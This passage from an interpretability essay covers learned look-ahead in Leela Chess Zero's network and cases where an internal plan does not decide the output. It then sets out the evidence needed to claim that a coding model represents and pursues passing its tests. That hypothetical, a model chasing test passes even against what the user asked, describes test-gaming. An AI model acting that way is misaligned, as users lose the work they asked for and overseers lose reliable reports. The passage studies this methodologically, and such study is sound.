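Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, and researchers have studied whether the network also looks ahead by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz found that the network can process information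 about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

But a network can find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate.

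The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, but the network mostly played a quiet move instead. It did so even though the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the winning move higher in 97% of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also found that the training target for these positions would have put almost all the weight on the winning move.

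So finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search decides what the network does. Someone who discovered only the look-ahead would have predicted a checkmate. A language model could likewise work out how to achieve a goal and then do something else because of a habit that takes effect later in the computation.

### From "behaves as if" to "represents and pursues"

We can make claims of different strengths about the coding model, and they need different evidence:

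| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **It behaves as if it wanted the tests to pass.** | Its choices in varied tasks where passing the tests conflicts with other likely goals, such as doing what the user asked |
| **It acts on beliefs about what will pass.** | Copies with opposite beliefs about the tests write different programs, each suited to what that copy believes |
| **It represents passing the tests.** | Researchers can read from its internal activity whether it expects to pass, better than they could from the prompt alone |
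| **This representation guides its choices.** | Editing the representation changes its programs in the predicted way, and random edits of the same size do not |
| **It represents passing the tests as a goal and pursues it.** | It also compares ways to pass, finds another when one is blocked, and bases its final answer on the comparison |

Evidence that a model represents something does not show that the representation guides its behavior. Earlier probes of a Sokoban agent predicted its moves partly from channels that were only correlated with its plan. Redirecting the agent's own movements with such a probe succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% when Taufeeque and colleagues edited the relevant channels directly.

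Each claim should also state which situations it covers. If all the evidence comes from programming, we can say only that the model represents and pursues passing the tests when it is programming. To say that it wants to pass tests in general, researchers would have to find the same representation guiding its choices in other work, such as a written exam or a safety evaluation.
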